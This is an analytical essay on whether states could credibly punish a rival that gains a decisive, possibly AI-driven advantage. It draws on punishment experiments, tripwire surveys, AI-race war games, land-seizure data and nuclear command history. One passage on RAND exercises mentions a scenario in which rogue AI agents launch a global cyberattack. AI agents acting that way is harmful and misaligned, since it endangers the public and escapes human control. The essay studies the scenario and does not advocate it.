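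People may punish a free rider they will meet again because they hope to benefit from that person's better behaviour later. Fehr and Gaechter (2003), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, ruled out this motive by reshuffling groups of four after every round, so that no one met the same person twice. Each of the 240 students received 20 units a round. Every unit paid into the pot returned 0.4 to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained 0.6. In six of the twelve rounds, members could also punish each other, and each unit spent on punishment took three from its target.

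About 84% of the students punished someone at least once, and about a third did so more than five times in six rounds. Contributions were high when students could punish and collapsed when they could not. The punishers had nothing to gain, because any free rider who reformed would benefit only strangers. Anger at free riders again seems to have been the immediate motive. Researchers later ran costly-punishment games in 15 very different societies and found some willingness to punish in all of them, though the amount varied greatly.

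### When punishment gets weaker or the target can hit back

The students in these experiments could punish cheaply and effectively, and their targets could not respond. Two later experiments each changed one of these conditions.

Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann, in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (2008), ran the game with five levels of punishment capacity, so that one unit spent on punishment took between zero and four units from the target. Contributions rose with each increase in capacity, and at the highest levels members contributed almost everything. Below a certain level, punishment could not stop cooperation from decaying, and the group ended up poorer than if nobody had been able to punish. The threat in the previous section's example also failed abruptly once the punisher had lost enough capacity.

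*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) tested whether players remain willing to punish when their targets can retaliate. Punishment was as effective as in games without retaliation, but its targets could pay to punish the punisher, and they did so in about a quarter of cases. Cooperative players became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no means of punishment.

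This is the laboratory result that bears most directly on late threats, because the punishers could still punish, but fear of retaliation was enough to deter them. They faced people no stronger than themselves, with only a little money at stake. A government facing a newly dominant rival would have far more to fear.

In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), Nikiforakis, Normann and Brian Wallace studied groups in which some members could punish more effectively than others. The weaker members punished less, but cooperation held up about as well as in equal groups with the same average effectiveness, because the stronger members did more of the punishing. In a contest between two great powers, the weaker side may have no strong third party to punish its rival for it.

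Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that even the basic willingness to punish depends on the circumstances. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. Many people refuse low offers, giving up money to punish the proposer. In Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel's *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered without a delay, but 60–80% when they had to wait about ten minutes. Steffen Andersen and colleagues' *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) used sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees in poor villages in north-east India. As the sums grew, refusals of equally unfair offers fell towards zero.

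Both results cast doubt on threats of slow, expensive punishment, such as long sanctions or a deliberate war. When Andersen and colleagues raised the stakes, both the insult and the price of avenging it grew, and the price had the greater effect. People whose country has lost territory or lives may still feel an anger that no sum of money can produce in a laboratory.

### Revenge as a reason to believe in retaliation

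McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, argue that this anger is what makes nuclear deterrence work. People expect a second strike, even though it would recover nothing, because they know from their own feelings how much people who have been wronged want to hit back. They think the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred exploitation, and that it does this by making retaliation feel good enough to distort the calculation of costs. Someone who first considered whether revenge would deter anyone in future would be less frightening than someone who wanted it for its own sake.

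They distinguish revenge from negative reciprocity, a less emotional tit-for-tat that aims for a proportionate response. Their argument also doesn't require every leader to be vengeful, because leaders can commit the state in advance to retaliate as an avenger would, automatically, irreversibly and out of proportion.

If McDermott and colleagues are right, the desire for revenge supplies the will to punish that the game theory in the previous section leaves out, but only where there is something to avenge. They doubt the credibility of threats over a red line whose crossing does not endanger the punisher's identity or welfare. Their example is President Obama's warning over chemical weapons in Syria, which the Syrian government ignored without consequence. A rival that finished a superintelligence might not have harmed anyone yet. Its competitors would have good reason to be afraid, but fear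 does not make people want to retaliate for its own sake. If the rival then used its new power to attack, the victim would be angry but might no longer have the means to retaliate.

Much of their evidence comes from evolutionary theory and general psychology, not from tests of how leaders behave. *Let Me Sleep on It* also suggests a limit to their argument, since most of its players calmed down within ten minutes. A government that launches missiles within minutes of an attack may still be acting in anger, but one that must spend months persuading allies and moving troops probably won't be.

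Attacks can also strengthen the resolve of a state that has not lost anyone, an effect that Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call provocation in *Coercion and Provocation*. Threats and force often seem to make a target less willing to give in, even though they raise the expected harm from resisting. They attribute this to a concern for reputation and honour. If they are right, a successful rival that threatened its competitors might restore some of the will to punish that its success had weakened. But punishment could also provoke a rival that might otherwise have been content with its gains.

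### Whether dead soldiers bring a country into a war

Governments rely on a desire for revenge when they station small tripwire forces on an ally's border. An invader would have to kill some of the troops, and the public at home would then supposedly demand war. Schelling wrote that such troops can die in a way that "guarantees that the action cannot stop there".

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested part of this idea in a survey and reported the results in a 2018 Good Authority article on American forces in South Korea. They showed 1,200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

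| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the victim country | No troops | +3 |
| A few thousand US troops there | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Even odds of success | Near-certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure | Near-certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties | Several hundred | −8 |
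| More than 10,000 US casualties | Several hundred | −17 |

The two features that mattered most, expected casualties and the chance of victory, are the ones a rival's success would change. If a rival became strong enough to turn a near-certain victory with few casualties into a probable defeat with many, support for intervening would fall by about 32 points, assuming the two effects add up. The presence of American troops would raise support by three points.

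In the survey's scenarios, however, the invader had not directly attacked the American troops, and such an attack is what is supposed to trigger the response. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) filled this gap with two further experiments. Attacks on troops abroad increased Americans' support for escalation only modestly. The increase seemed to reflect a desire for revenge more than concern for the country's reputation, which fits McDermott and colleagues' account of the motive but suggests that the motive is weaker than they suppose. Musgrave and Ward published the research in 2023 as "The Tripwire Effect", and a Cato Institute programme about it called American reliance on tripwire forces misguided.

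Dan Reiter and Paul Poast had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). They argue that soldiers' deaths need not create a strong public motive to intervene, and that even if they did, an attacker might still strike, hoping to achieve a fait accompli that it could then defend. They think forces large enough to shift the local balance of power do deter, mainly by denial.

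The survey respondents were ordinary Americans imagining a war. Presidents take account of public opinion but can act without it, and leaders may care more about reputation than the public does. Real attacks also come with photographs, names and funerals, which a written scenario can't reproduce.

### What players do in simulated AI races

Tabletop exercises involve people closer to government and let them respond to each other. In *Intelligence Rising*, the best-known exercise on AI races, teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The exercise's creators based their account of how players behave on 43 games.

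Governments that fall behind in these games sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Katzke and Futerman report that the runners-up regularly end up in direct military conflict. The game's creators write that, without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, deployment "could be perceived as an existential threat" to countries not allied with the deployer. Steps short of force can also raise the risk of war. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

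In these cases the players use force before the leader succeeds, as models of preventive war predict. Dustin Tingley found similar behaviour in the laboratory in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), where players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. People in experiments usually cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other, but here a longer future led to more wasteful outcomes, because a player who was about to weaken had more to lose by waiting.

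Players who attack early may still fail to stop their rival. MIRI's 2025 essay describes two exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and the situation became stable. The author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was limited.

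These games are better evidence about the will to punish than about the capacity to do it. Players decide whether to sabotage a rival, but the rules or the facilitators usually decide how much damage the sabotage does. If the designers believe that AI projects recover quickly, sabotage will rarely stop one in their game. The players' readiness to try it repeatedly is more informative, because it suggests that they consider covert attacks worth using even when the attacks only delay a rival.

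*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which the research organisation RAND had participants advise the American president during an AI crisis. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support after crossing a threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

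Participants who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could destabilize relations with China. Others worried more about the safety of the technology and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. So the belief that the winner will keep its lead, which makes late punishment look hopeless, also made people more willing to take risks early.

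The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about a crisis over AGI developed by China, which comes closer to the situation of a government that must decide whether to punish after its rival has succeeded. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments. They struggled to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and work out how to contain the danger. A government might spend the first days after a rival's success trying to find out whether the rival had succeeded.

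A state might also not know whom to punish. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers four runs of its Robot Insurgency scenario, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself.

These exercises are few and short, and their players know that nobody will die. Girven, also of RAND, presents its two-hour sessions as a way to prepare for crises rather than predict them. Players may be bolder than real officials because their mistakes have no real consequences, or more cautious because they have not spent years in a rivalry with the other side.

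## The record of land seized before anyone could respond

Since the First World War, many governments have had to decide whether to fight to get back an island, a strip of border or a whole province that a neighbour had just seized. Unlike players in a war game, their leaders would have been sending real soldiers to die. Most of these governments still had nearly all their armed forces, so those that did nothing usually lacked the will to fight rather than the means.

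### How a fait accompli works

Dan Altman, the political scientist who collected the main data on these seizures, explains the tactic with a robbery in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018). An armed criminal meets a rich man holding a wallet. The criminal could shoot the man and take the wallet, threaten to shoot and wait for him to hand it over, or just grab it and bet that he won't fight to get it back. Altman calls these brute force, coercion and the fait accompli. Iraq used brute force against Kuwait in 1990, Germany coerced Czechoslovakia into giving up the Sudetenland in 1938, and Russia presented Ukraine with a fait accompli in Crimea in 2014.

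A state that tries to seize land before anyone can respond has to want something limited. If it wanted the whole country, the owner would have little to lose by fighting. It also has to move fast, often by surprise, before the owner can reinforce the place or make a clear threat. Altman points out that the seizing state doesn't need a believable threat of its own while taking the land, because it isn't asking for anything. It needs one afterwards, to keep what it has taken.

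Once the attacker has seized the land, it stops and digs in, and the owner must start a fight to get the land back. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this reversal: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". Soldiers who would have fired on a landing party without hesitation now need an order from their government to start a war, and the government has time to think about how the war might go.

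Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, reports from Altman's research that a vigorous military response during a land seizure is often enough to make it fail. The challenger chose the tactic to avoid a war, so it may well back off if it finds itself in one on the first day. A month later, the same response would meet an enemy that had brought in reinforcements and told its public that the land was theirs.

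*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger looking for gains it can make without permission and an opponent trying to block them. A state can win such a contest without convincing its opponent that it would fight. Political scientists have usually studied crises as contests of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it would.

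### How many seizures, and how many wars

Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, compared the two methods using new data on every "land grab" since 1918, defined as an attempt to conquer a small part of another state. From 1918 to 2016, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, while only 13 publicly declared threats led another state to hand over territory.

The second count leaves out private threats, which may have produced some quiet handovers. Closing the gap would take about a hundred such handovers, which seems unlikely. The ratio also doesn't measure how often each method works when a state tries it. A government that expects its threats to fail may never make them, and one that makes a threat may be refused. The gap is still discouraging for anyone relying on threats, since states that wanted land mostly didn't bother to make them.

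In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman found that only attempts to conquer whole states nearly disappeared after 1945. Earlier scholars had concluded that conquest in general did, especially after 1975, because governments came to accept a norm against changing borders by force. According to Colas's summary of the data, states have tried to conquer a whole state four times since 1945 and have made 65 limited land grabs. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large territory, but since then they have usually taken a small area and then tried to avoid war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

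Altman infers that threats of war deter states from aggression likely to start one, but not from taking land as such. On this reading, governments avoid large conquests that would almost certainly bring a response and attempt small ones that might not.

The newest figures are in Altman's book *Taking Territory* (Cornell University Press, 2026). It draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, where Altman was once a fellow. This count doesn't replace the 112 land grabs, a narrower category, because it includes attempts of every size and covers eight more years.

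Island seizures show most clearly how rarely taking land leads to war. Altman found 36 "island grabs" since 1918, or 28 excluding repeats. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, provoked a war. Over that period, no third country fired a shot to defend the victim.

Seizures on land are more dangerous. Altman's *Taking Territory* traces many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis in which the challenger misjudged its opponent. By Altman's count, nuclear powers have fought each other only twice. China and the Soviet Union clashed in 1969 over Zhenbao, an island in a river on their border, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 at Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir. In 2018 Altman thought a miscalculated Russian or Chinese fait accompli was probably the most likely way for the United States to end up at war with either country.

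The 36 island grabs include the Falklands, which Argentina held for only 74 days, so the number of seizures overstates the number of lasting gains. A seizure that led to no war may not last either, since a government can hand land back after negotiations.

The motives for these seizures matter too, because a threat has to frighten whoever makes the decision. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the land's resources or the ethnicity of its inhabitants mostly couldn't explain why states fight over remarkably small areas. They argue that states more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that the roots often lie in the career incentives of military officers. If so, threatening sanctions is a poor way to deter those officers, because sanctions would fall on the whole country over several years, whereas an officer who takes a hill may be a national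 hero within a week.

### Taking it slice by slice

A single small loss may not be worth a war, even if several together might be. Maass studied states that exploit this by making a series of limited faits accomplis against the same rival. This strategy is called "salami tactics," after the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi's boast that he cut off parts of rival parties like slices of salami.

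Maass's model has two steps. A state decides whether to take a slice, and its rival then decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate. Let $i$ be the influence the rival has just lost, $x$ the further losses it fears if it gives in, $v$ the chance that retaliating would reverse the seizure, and $r$ the cost of retaliating. The rival accepts the loss when

$$r > v(i + x)$$

Suppose the slice is worth 4, the rival fears losing another 6, and it would lose 3 by retaliating. The rival will retaliate if it sees more than a 30% chance of getting the slice back. If the challenger fortifies the place and lowers that chance to 20%, the rival will give in. At a chance of zero, retaliation isn't worth even a very small loss. Maass writes that punishing an irreversible gain may be "morally satisfying but strategically counterproductive", since it risks a larger conflict with no way to recover what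 was lost. The formula leaves out that moral satisfaction. If leaders value it, as the experiments on revenge suggest, they will sometimes retaliate where they would give in under the model.

According to Maass, salami tactics appeal most when retaliation would hurt the rival, when the gain would be hard to reverse, when making it takes few resources, when the rival doesn't fear much further aggression, and when the challenger expects more gains to follow. The last two conditions conflict, so challengers work hard to look satisfied. They claim a legal right to the land, promise to stop there, or blame the seizure on local rebels.

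A challenger may also seize land when it fully expects to be punished. If the gains are worth 10, the chance of losing them again is 10%, and the seizure itself brings losses of 1, the challenger will act unless it expects the punishment to inflict losses greater than 8.

Maass's older example is the American annexation of Florida from Spain. In 1810 President Madison sent an agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida, and annexed the area around Baton Rouge after rebels took the Spanish fort there. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, officially pursuing the Seminoles, seized every remaining Spanish fort but one. President Monroe's government publicly disowned Jackson's conduct but used it in the negotiations. Spain agreed to cede Florida the following year.

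The Spanish could hardly have retaliated. They were fighting rebels across Latin America, and the American negotiator, John Quincy Adams, threatened to recognize the new republics there. Spain hoped for help from the European powers, but in 1818 they agreed not to give it any military aid. Each seizure also left fewer Spanish soldiers in Florida to resist the next one. Adams warned the Spanish that if they waited much longer, they would no longer have Florida to give. The case therefore partly concerns Spain's means to retaliate, and most land grabs hardly affect a rival's means.

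Maass chose Florida and Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine because they closely fit the model's conditions. These cases show how the reasoning can work in real governments, but we can't use cases chosen for their fit to estimate how often the model would be wrong.

In Hastey's model of shifting power, any shift can be enough for a rising state to challenge a declining one, provided that seizing the prize takes little effort. Political scientists who study power transitions have generally expected such a challenge only once the two states are nearly equal. The model also produces war under weaker conditions than earlier models of shifting power did. Its rising state can simply take something, as well as make demands and wait for concessions as it does in Powell's model.

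Hastey tested the idea on China, which has taken disputed features in the South China Sea but has not seized the islands it disputes with Japan in the East China Sea. China's power was growing in both places, so it could have behaved differently because it stood to lose more by seizing territory in one than in the other. But Japan is much stronger than Vietnam or the Philippines and differs from them in other ways, so comparing one rising state's behaviour in two seas can't separate the possible causes.

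### Four seizures compared

Crimea, the Falklands, Kargil and Kuwait show what happened next when the loser had different things left to fight with.

| Seizure | Forces left to punish it | Main reason to hesitate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | Nearly all of Britain's | Distance and losses at sea | Britain retook the islands in 74 days |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Few of Kuwait's; all of its allies' | A war against a large army | A coalition expelled Iraq within seven months |
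| Kargil, 1999 | Nearly all of India's | Pakistan's nuclear weapons | India retook most of the heights, and Pakistan withdrew |
| Crimea, 2014 | Most of Ukraine's army, in poor condition; all of NATO's | A wider Russian invasion and nuclear war | Western sanctions; Russia kept Crimea |

When Argentina seized the Falklands, its military rulers expected Britain to protest and then accept the loss. The islands were about 8,000 miles from Britain and had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. But Britain still had a navy that could retake them, and sent it. The war killed 255 British servicemen and 649 Argentines. Argentina might have done better to wait, since Britain had recently agreed to sell one of the two aircraft carriers it sent south. Britain's nuclear weapons played no visible part, as few people believed it would use them over the islands.

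Britain also went to war although the landing had killed none of its soldiers on the islands. The invaders had overpowered a small party of Royal Marines and sent them home. The insult and the fate of the islanders were apparently enough, which suggests that a state can be moved to respond even when none of its soldiers have died.

**Kargil.** Over the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts that Indian soldiers normally left empty in the coldest months. The posts were on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan's leaders could hope that India would be too afraid of escalation to respond.

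India fought uphill for about two months and lost more than 500 soldiers. Influenced by the nuclear danger, the government ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control, even though attacking Pakistan's supply routes beyond it would have made the job easier. In July, under American pressure, Pakistan agreed to withdraw. India could contain the risk because it aimed only to recover particular peaks on its own side, which gave it a natural stopping point that a government with nothing to recover would have lacked.

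In February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia set up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, and took over the peninsula's parliament, airports and military bases. According to Colas, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and almost its entire navy, with one Ukrainian casualty. Ukraine's new interim government told its forces not to resist because it had no American military support and feared that fighting would give Russia a pretext for a larger invasion.

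The United States had lost nothing and could have fought, but President Obama ruled it out, saying "We don't need a war". Western governments chose punishments that carried little risk for themselves. They suspended Russia from the G8 group of large economies and imposed sanctions, which the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, said had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. Falling oil prices were also hurting Russia, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the sanctions caused. Maass thinks Putin expected some punishment but less economic damage than followed, because oil was still near $100 a barrel for months after the annexation. Meanwhile, Putin's approval rating rose by about 20 points to over 80%.

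When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the punishers had the means and the will for a moderate punishment, and they carried it out. The threat of it hadn't deterred Russia, and the punishment didn't make Russia leave. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. Ukraine, which had rebuilt its army since 2014, fought back and struck Russian bases and ships in Crimea. It had chosen restraint in 2014 at a bad moment, and because it kept most of its country, it could choose differently later.

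Iraq overran Kuwait within two days in August 1990. The emir fled to Saudi Arabia, some of the armed forces escaped, and the government in exile still controlled large investments abroad. But Kuwait could no longer do Iraq serious harm on its own. It is the only one of the four cases in which the victim lost nearly all its means of punishing the attacker.

The United States and more than 30 other countries reversed Iraq's conquest of Kuwait. Their forces were intact because Iraq had not attacked them, and they had months to move troops into Saudi Arabia. They also had their own reasons to act, chiefly the danger to Saudi Arabia and to the world's oil supply. Iraq had no nuclear weapon. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have given outside governments more reason to defend only Saudi Arabia and leave Kuwait under Iraqi control.

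Kuwait shows that punishment can work even when the victim is helpless, as long as someone else can do it. In laboratory groups, too, the members who could punish most effectively did much of the punishing for the others. But outsiders seldom fight for a victim, and none did so for the victims of island grabs, for Spain in 1818 or for Ukraine in 2014. Altman classes Kuwait as brute force because Iraq took the entire state, and that may be partly why outsiders came to Kuwait's aid. Small seizures leave the victim able to punish but often unwilling, and they rarely interest anyone else. A conquest like Iraq's might bring in outsiders, but they have to be strong enough to win. If a rival's success gave it an advantage over every other state at once, no outsider would be strong enough to punish it, as the United States was in 1990.

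### Seizures that never happened

Altman's data include only attempted land seizures, not those a government considered but dropped because it feared the response. The 112 land grabs therefore show that threats of punishment often fail, but not how often they succeed.

A list of land grabs would leave out West Berlin, which the Soviet Union blockaded and threatened but never seized. For four decades the city lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by Soviet forces that could have overrun it quickly. Altman cites the Western garrison there as a precedent for deterring faits accomplis.

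The low rate of war is also weak evidence that owners won't fight. Suppose there were 100 disputed islands, and the owners of half of them would fight to get theirs back. A challenger that could tell which owners would fight would seize only the other islands. No seizure would ever lead to war, and an observer would wrongly conclude that owners never fight. The rate of one war in 36 island grabs therefore reflects how carefully challengers pick their targets as much as how readily owners give in. The cases in which a challenger guessed wrong may be better evidence of the owners' will.

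The data are also a poor guide to governments that have lost the means to punish, because Altman's definition of a fait accompli requires the challenger to leave its opponent's forces intact. The only evidence on such governments comes from unusual cases such as Kuwait and the slower case of Spanish Florida.

### Putting troops there first

If the problem is that the defender has to start the fight after land is seized, the obvious remedy is a tripwire force, which makes the challenger start it. Altman concludes that tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis. A clear declaration of policy does not always work.

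Colas reports that most faits accomplis since 1990 took place on land without a garrison. This is some evidence that garrisons deter, but it isn't enough to show that they do. If 90% of disputed land had no troops on it, most seizures would happen there even if challengers ignored troops entirely. Governments also tend to station soldiers on land they care about, so a challenger that avoids garrisons may be avoiding places whose owners would fight anyway. Colas mentions both explanations and suggests that the lack of a garrison is at least a sign that the owner may not value the land much.

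The four cases offer mixed evidence that garrisons deter seizures. Pakistan took posts at Kargil that India had left empty. The Falklands had a garrison, but it was too small to delay Argentina for more than a few hours and did not deter it. In Crimea, thousands of Ukrainian servicemen were on their bases, but Russia took the bases anyway because nobody had ordered the servicemen to fight. A garrison works as a tripwire only if the challenger expects it to resist.

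Maass is more sceptical of tripwires than Altman. A tripwire works only if a government decides to intervene after the event, and Maass thinks governments are likely to lack the will when the land is of minor importance, unless leaders put their reputation as protectors first. Maass therefore prefers forces that can hold up an invader, and praises NATO's 2016 decision to send battalions to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, provided the battalions strengthen local defences. Altman advises concentrating on deterrence and reversal instead of defence. Surveys in which attacks on troops only modestly raised Americans' support for escalation favour Maass's view. So does the Falklands case, where the small garrison made no difference to the landing and Britain had to send a fleet to undo it.

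Stationing troops carries its own risk, since a rival may see it as a provocation or even a fait accompli. An announcement that troops are coming might prompt the seizure, as in Tarar's model, where a challenger strikes before the defender can prepare. Altman's example is the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan has no troops there, which Altman called a serious vulnerability in 2018. Deploying some would be risky, but the opportunity shrinks as China grows stronger. An ally's own soldiers also may not frighten the challenger enough, and stationing American soldiers may not be worth the cost and danger to the United States.

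Some proposals would give the defender a better option than war or surrender. Altman suggests that if China took only the largest of the Senkakus, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that remained empty. Maass recommends preparing sanctions, cyber operations and seizures of unrelated targets, which a government might be willing to use. Colas proposes widening the quarrel, such as by linking Chinese student visas to China's conduct in the South China Sea. These measures address the lack of will by making retaliation easier to carry out. They still require the defender to have some means of retaliating, and the sanctions after the seizure of Crimea suggest that a punishment that is easy to carry out may not outweigh the value of the territory.

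None of these remedies has much of a track record. Russia took no land from the Baltic states or Poland between the collapse of the Soviet Union and the arrival of NATO's battalions in 2017, so the fact that it took none in the years just after is only weak evidence that the battalions deterred a seizure.

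## Strikes on leaders and command systems, and how states keep retaliation possible

An attack on a state's leaders and communications can leave its forces intact but unable to fight back, whereas a state that loses an island or a province usually keeps an army that could fight for it. The danger is greatest for nuclear forces, because nuclear states have worked hard to make sure nobody fires a weapon without an order.

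Suppose missiles hit a capital while the president and cabinet are meeting there, but every submarine and missile silo survives. The state can retaliate only if someone with authority is alive, knows what has happened, chooses a response and sends the order over a transmitter that still works. The crews then have to authenticate the order by checking it against codes they already hold, so that an impostor can't start a war. An attacker can prevent retaliation by stopping any one of these steps. If the officials who hold the codes are dead, for example, a crew may get a message from a surviving general and have no way of knowing whether it is genuine.

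In George's inequality, the damage $R$ that the weapons could do is unchanged, but the probability $p$ of retaliation falls towards zero. Crews who want revenge can do little if their weapons stay locked without a code.

### How few targets mattered

"The Delicate Balance of Terror" is mostly about bombers and their bases. Wohlstetter calculated that if the United States spread ten bombers over ten bases, in the strongest shelters imaginable, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a heavy missile attack. He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive an attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy sheltered targets. Submarines and airborne bombers were the hardest weapons to find, but they had severe problems receiving the decision, because an enemy could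 jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.

A failure at the third hurdle, getting the order to fire through, stops the whole force at once, whereas the other hurdles stop warheads one at a time. If each of 1,000 warheads has a 90% chance of clearing each of the four physical hurdles that follow an attack, about 656 would destroy their targets. If the order to fire also has a 90% chance of getting through, the average drops only to about 590. That average is misleading, because the attacker would suffer about 656 explosions nine times out of ten and none one time in ten.

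John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, argued in "Nuclear Decapitation" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1981–82) that fewer than 100 well-aimed warheads could damage American command centres and communications so badly that nobody could coordinate the surviving forces. He thought even 50 would probably be enough to stop the United States from directing its forces to any coherent purpose. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. He accepted that some bomber crews, submarine officers and silo crews might still do terrible damage on their own.

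Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that years of comparing missile numbers had led analysts to neglect the command network, which was the weaker part. The 1,000 Minuteman missiles sat in separate silos, but officers controlled them from only 100 underground launch centres. An attacker needed at least 1,000 warheads to destroy the silos but could target all the launch centres with 100. Crews in specially equipped aircraft could also launch the missiles by radio, which partly offset this weakness.

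According to Hermann, recognition grew in the early and mid-1980s that a small nuclear attack, or even sabotage or jamming, could disrupt command systems, and a major American effort to improve them was still under way in 1987. Leitenberg (2026), reviewing the Cold War forces of both sides, notes that hard, urgent targets were mainly missile silos but could also include hardened command centres.

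It is less clear that an attacker would ever have dared to try such a strike. It would have had to risk its cities on the chance that no surviving crew would launch, after killing the only people who could call those crews off. Wohlstetter had already objected to taking too much comfort from this kind of uncertainty. The attacker picks the moment and can study its victim's weak points for years, so a defender who is unsure how well its own forces would fare shouldn't assume that the attacker is equally unsure.

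### Authority handed out in advance

President Eisenhower dealt with the problem by authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 he allowed them to use the weapons against attacking aircraft. He signed a broader authorization in May 1957, and at the end of 1959 the Pentagon sent detailed instructions to senior commanders, including the head of the Strategic Air Command. The instructions allowed them to retaliate on their own authority if the Soviet Union attacked and there was no time to obtain a decision from the president or a successor. The government kept this secret for decades and declassified the main papers only after the Cold War.

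Delegation protects the ability to retaliate, since killing the president no longer stops the order. It may also strengthen the will to use it, because a general whose bases are under attack is probably less likely to hesitate than a president weighing the fate of the country. It can also let a commander act without consulting anyone, including allies, who could slow the decision. A Kennedy-era document in the National Security Archive's (2020) collection of declassified papers covers which foreign governments Washington needed to consult before using nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter had warned that a joint decision with allies would be even harder than a national one.

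Delegating launch authority lets more people start a nuclear war. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that a commander who couldn't reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". If ten commanders held such authority and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it wrongly every year, the chance that at least one would do so over 30 years would be about 26%.

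Kennedy and Johnson nonetheless left the arrangement in place. The instructions Johnson inherited and renewed, under the code name Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing after an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, or only one of the two countries had carried it out. Johnson's advisers called this dangerous, and he changed the instructions in October 1968.

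From 1962 the United States also fitted electronic locks to some of its weapons, so that a crew needed a code from higher command to arm them. Locks reduce the risk from delegation, but they bring back the problem delegation was meant to solve, because an attacker may be able to prevent retaliation by killing the people who hold the codes. Blair later said that the Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies it.

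### Firing before the warheads land

A government can also launch on warning, which means retaliating when satellites and radars detect incoming missiles, while its leaders are still alive. This protects its capacity to retaliate because its silos and transmitters are still working. It also avoids the commitment problem that a ruined country gains nothing from revenge, since the leaders decide before the destruction and may believe that missiles they don't use will soon be gone.

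An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Detecting it, confirming the warning, waking the president and sending the order use up much of that time, leaving perhaps ten minutes for the decision. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could leave almost no time to decide.

The computers and sensors behind such warnings have failed repeatedly. In November 1979 a training tape made American screens show a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused false warnings of missile launches. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Bombers allow more room for error than missiles. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Air Force could send bombers off on a doubtful warning with orders to turn back unless told to continue, but it could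 not recall a missile, so a decision to fire one would take longer and was less likely to be made at all.

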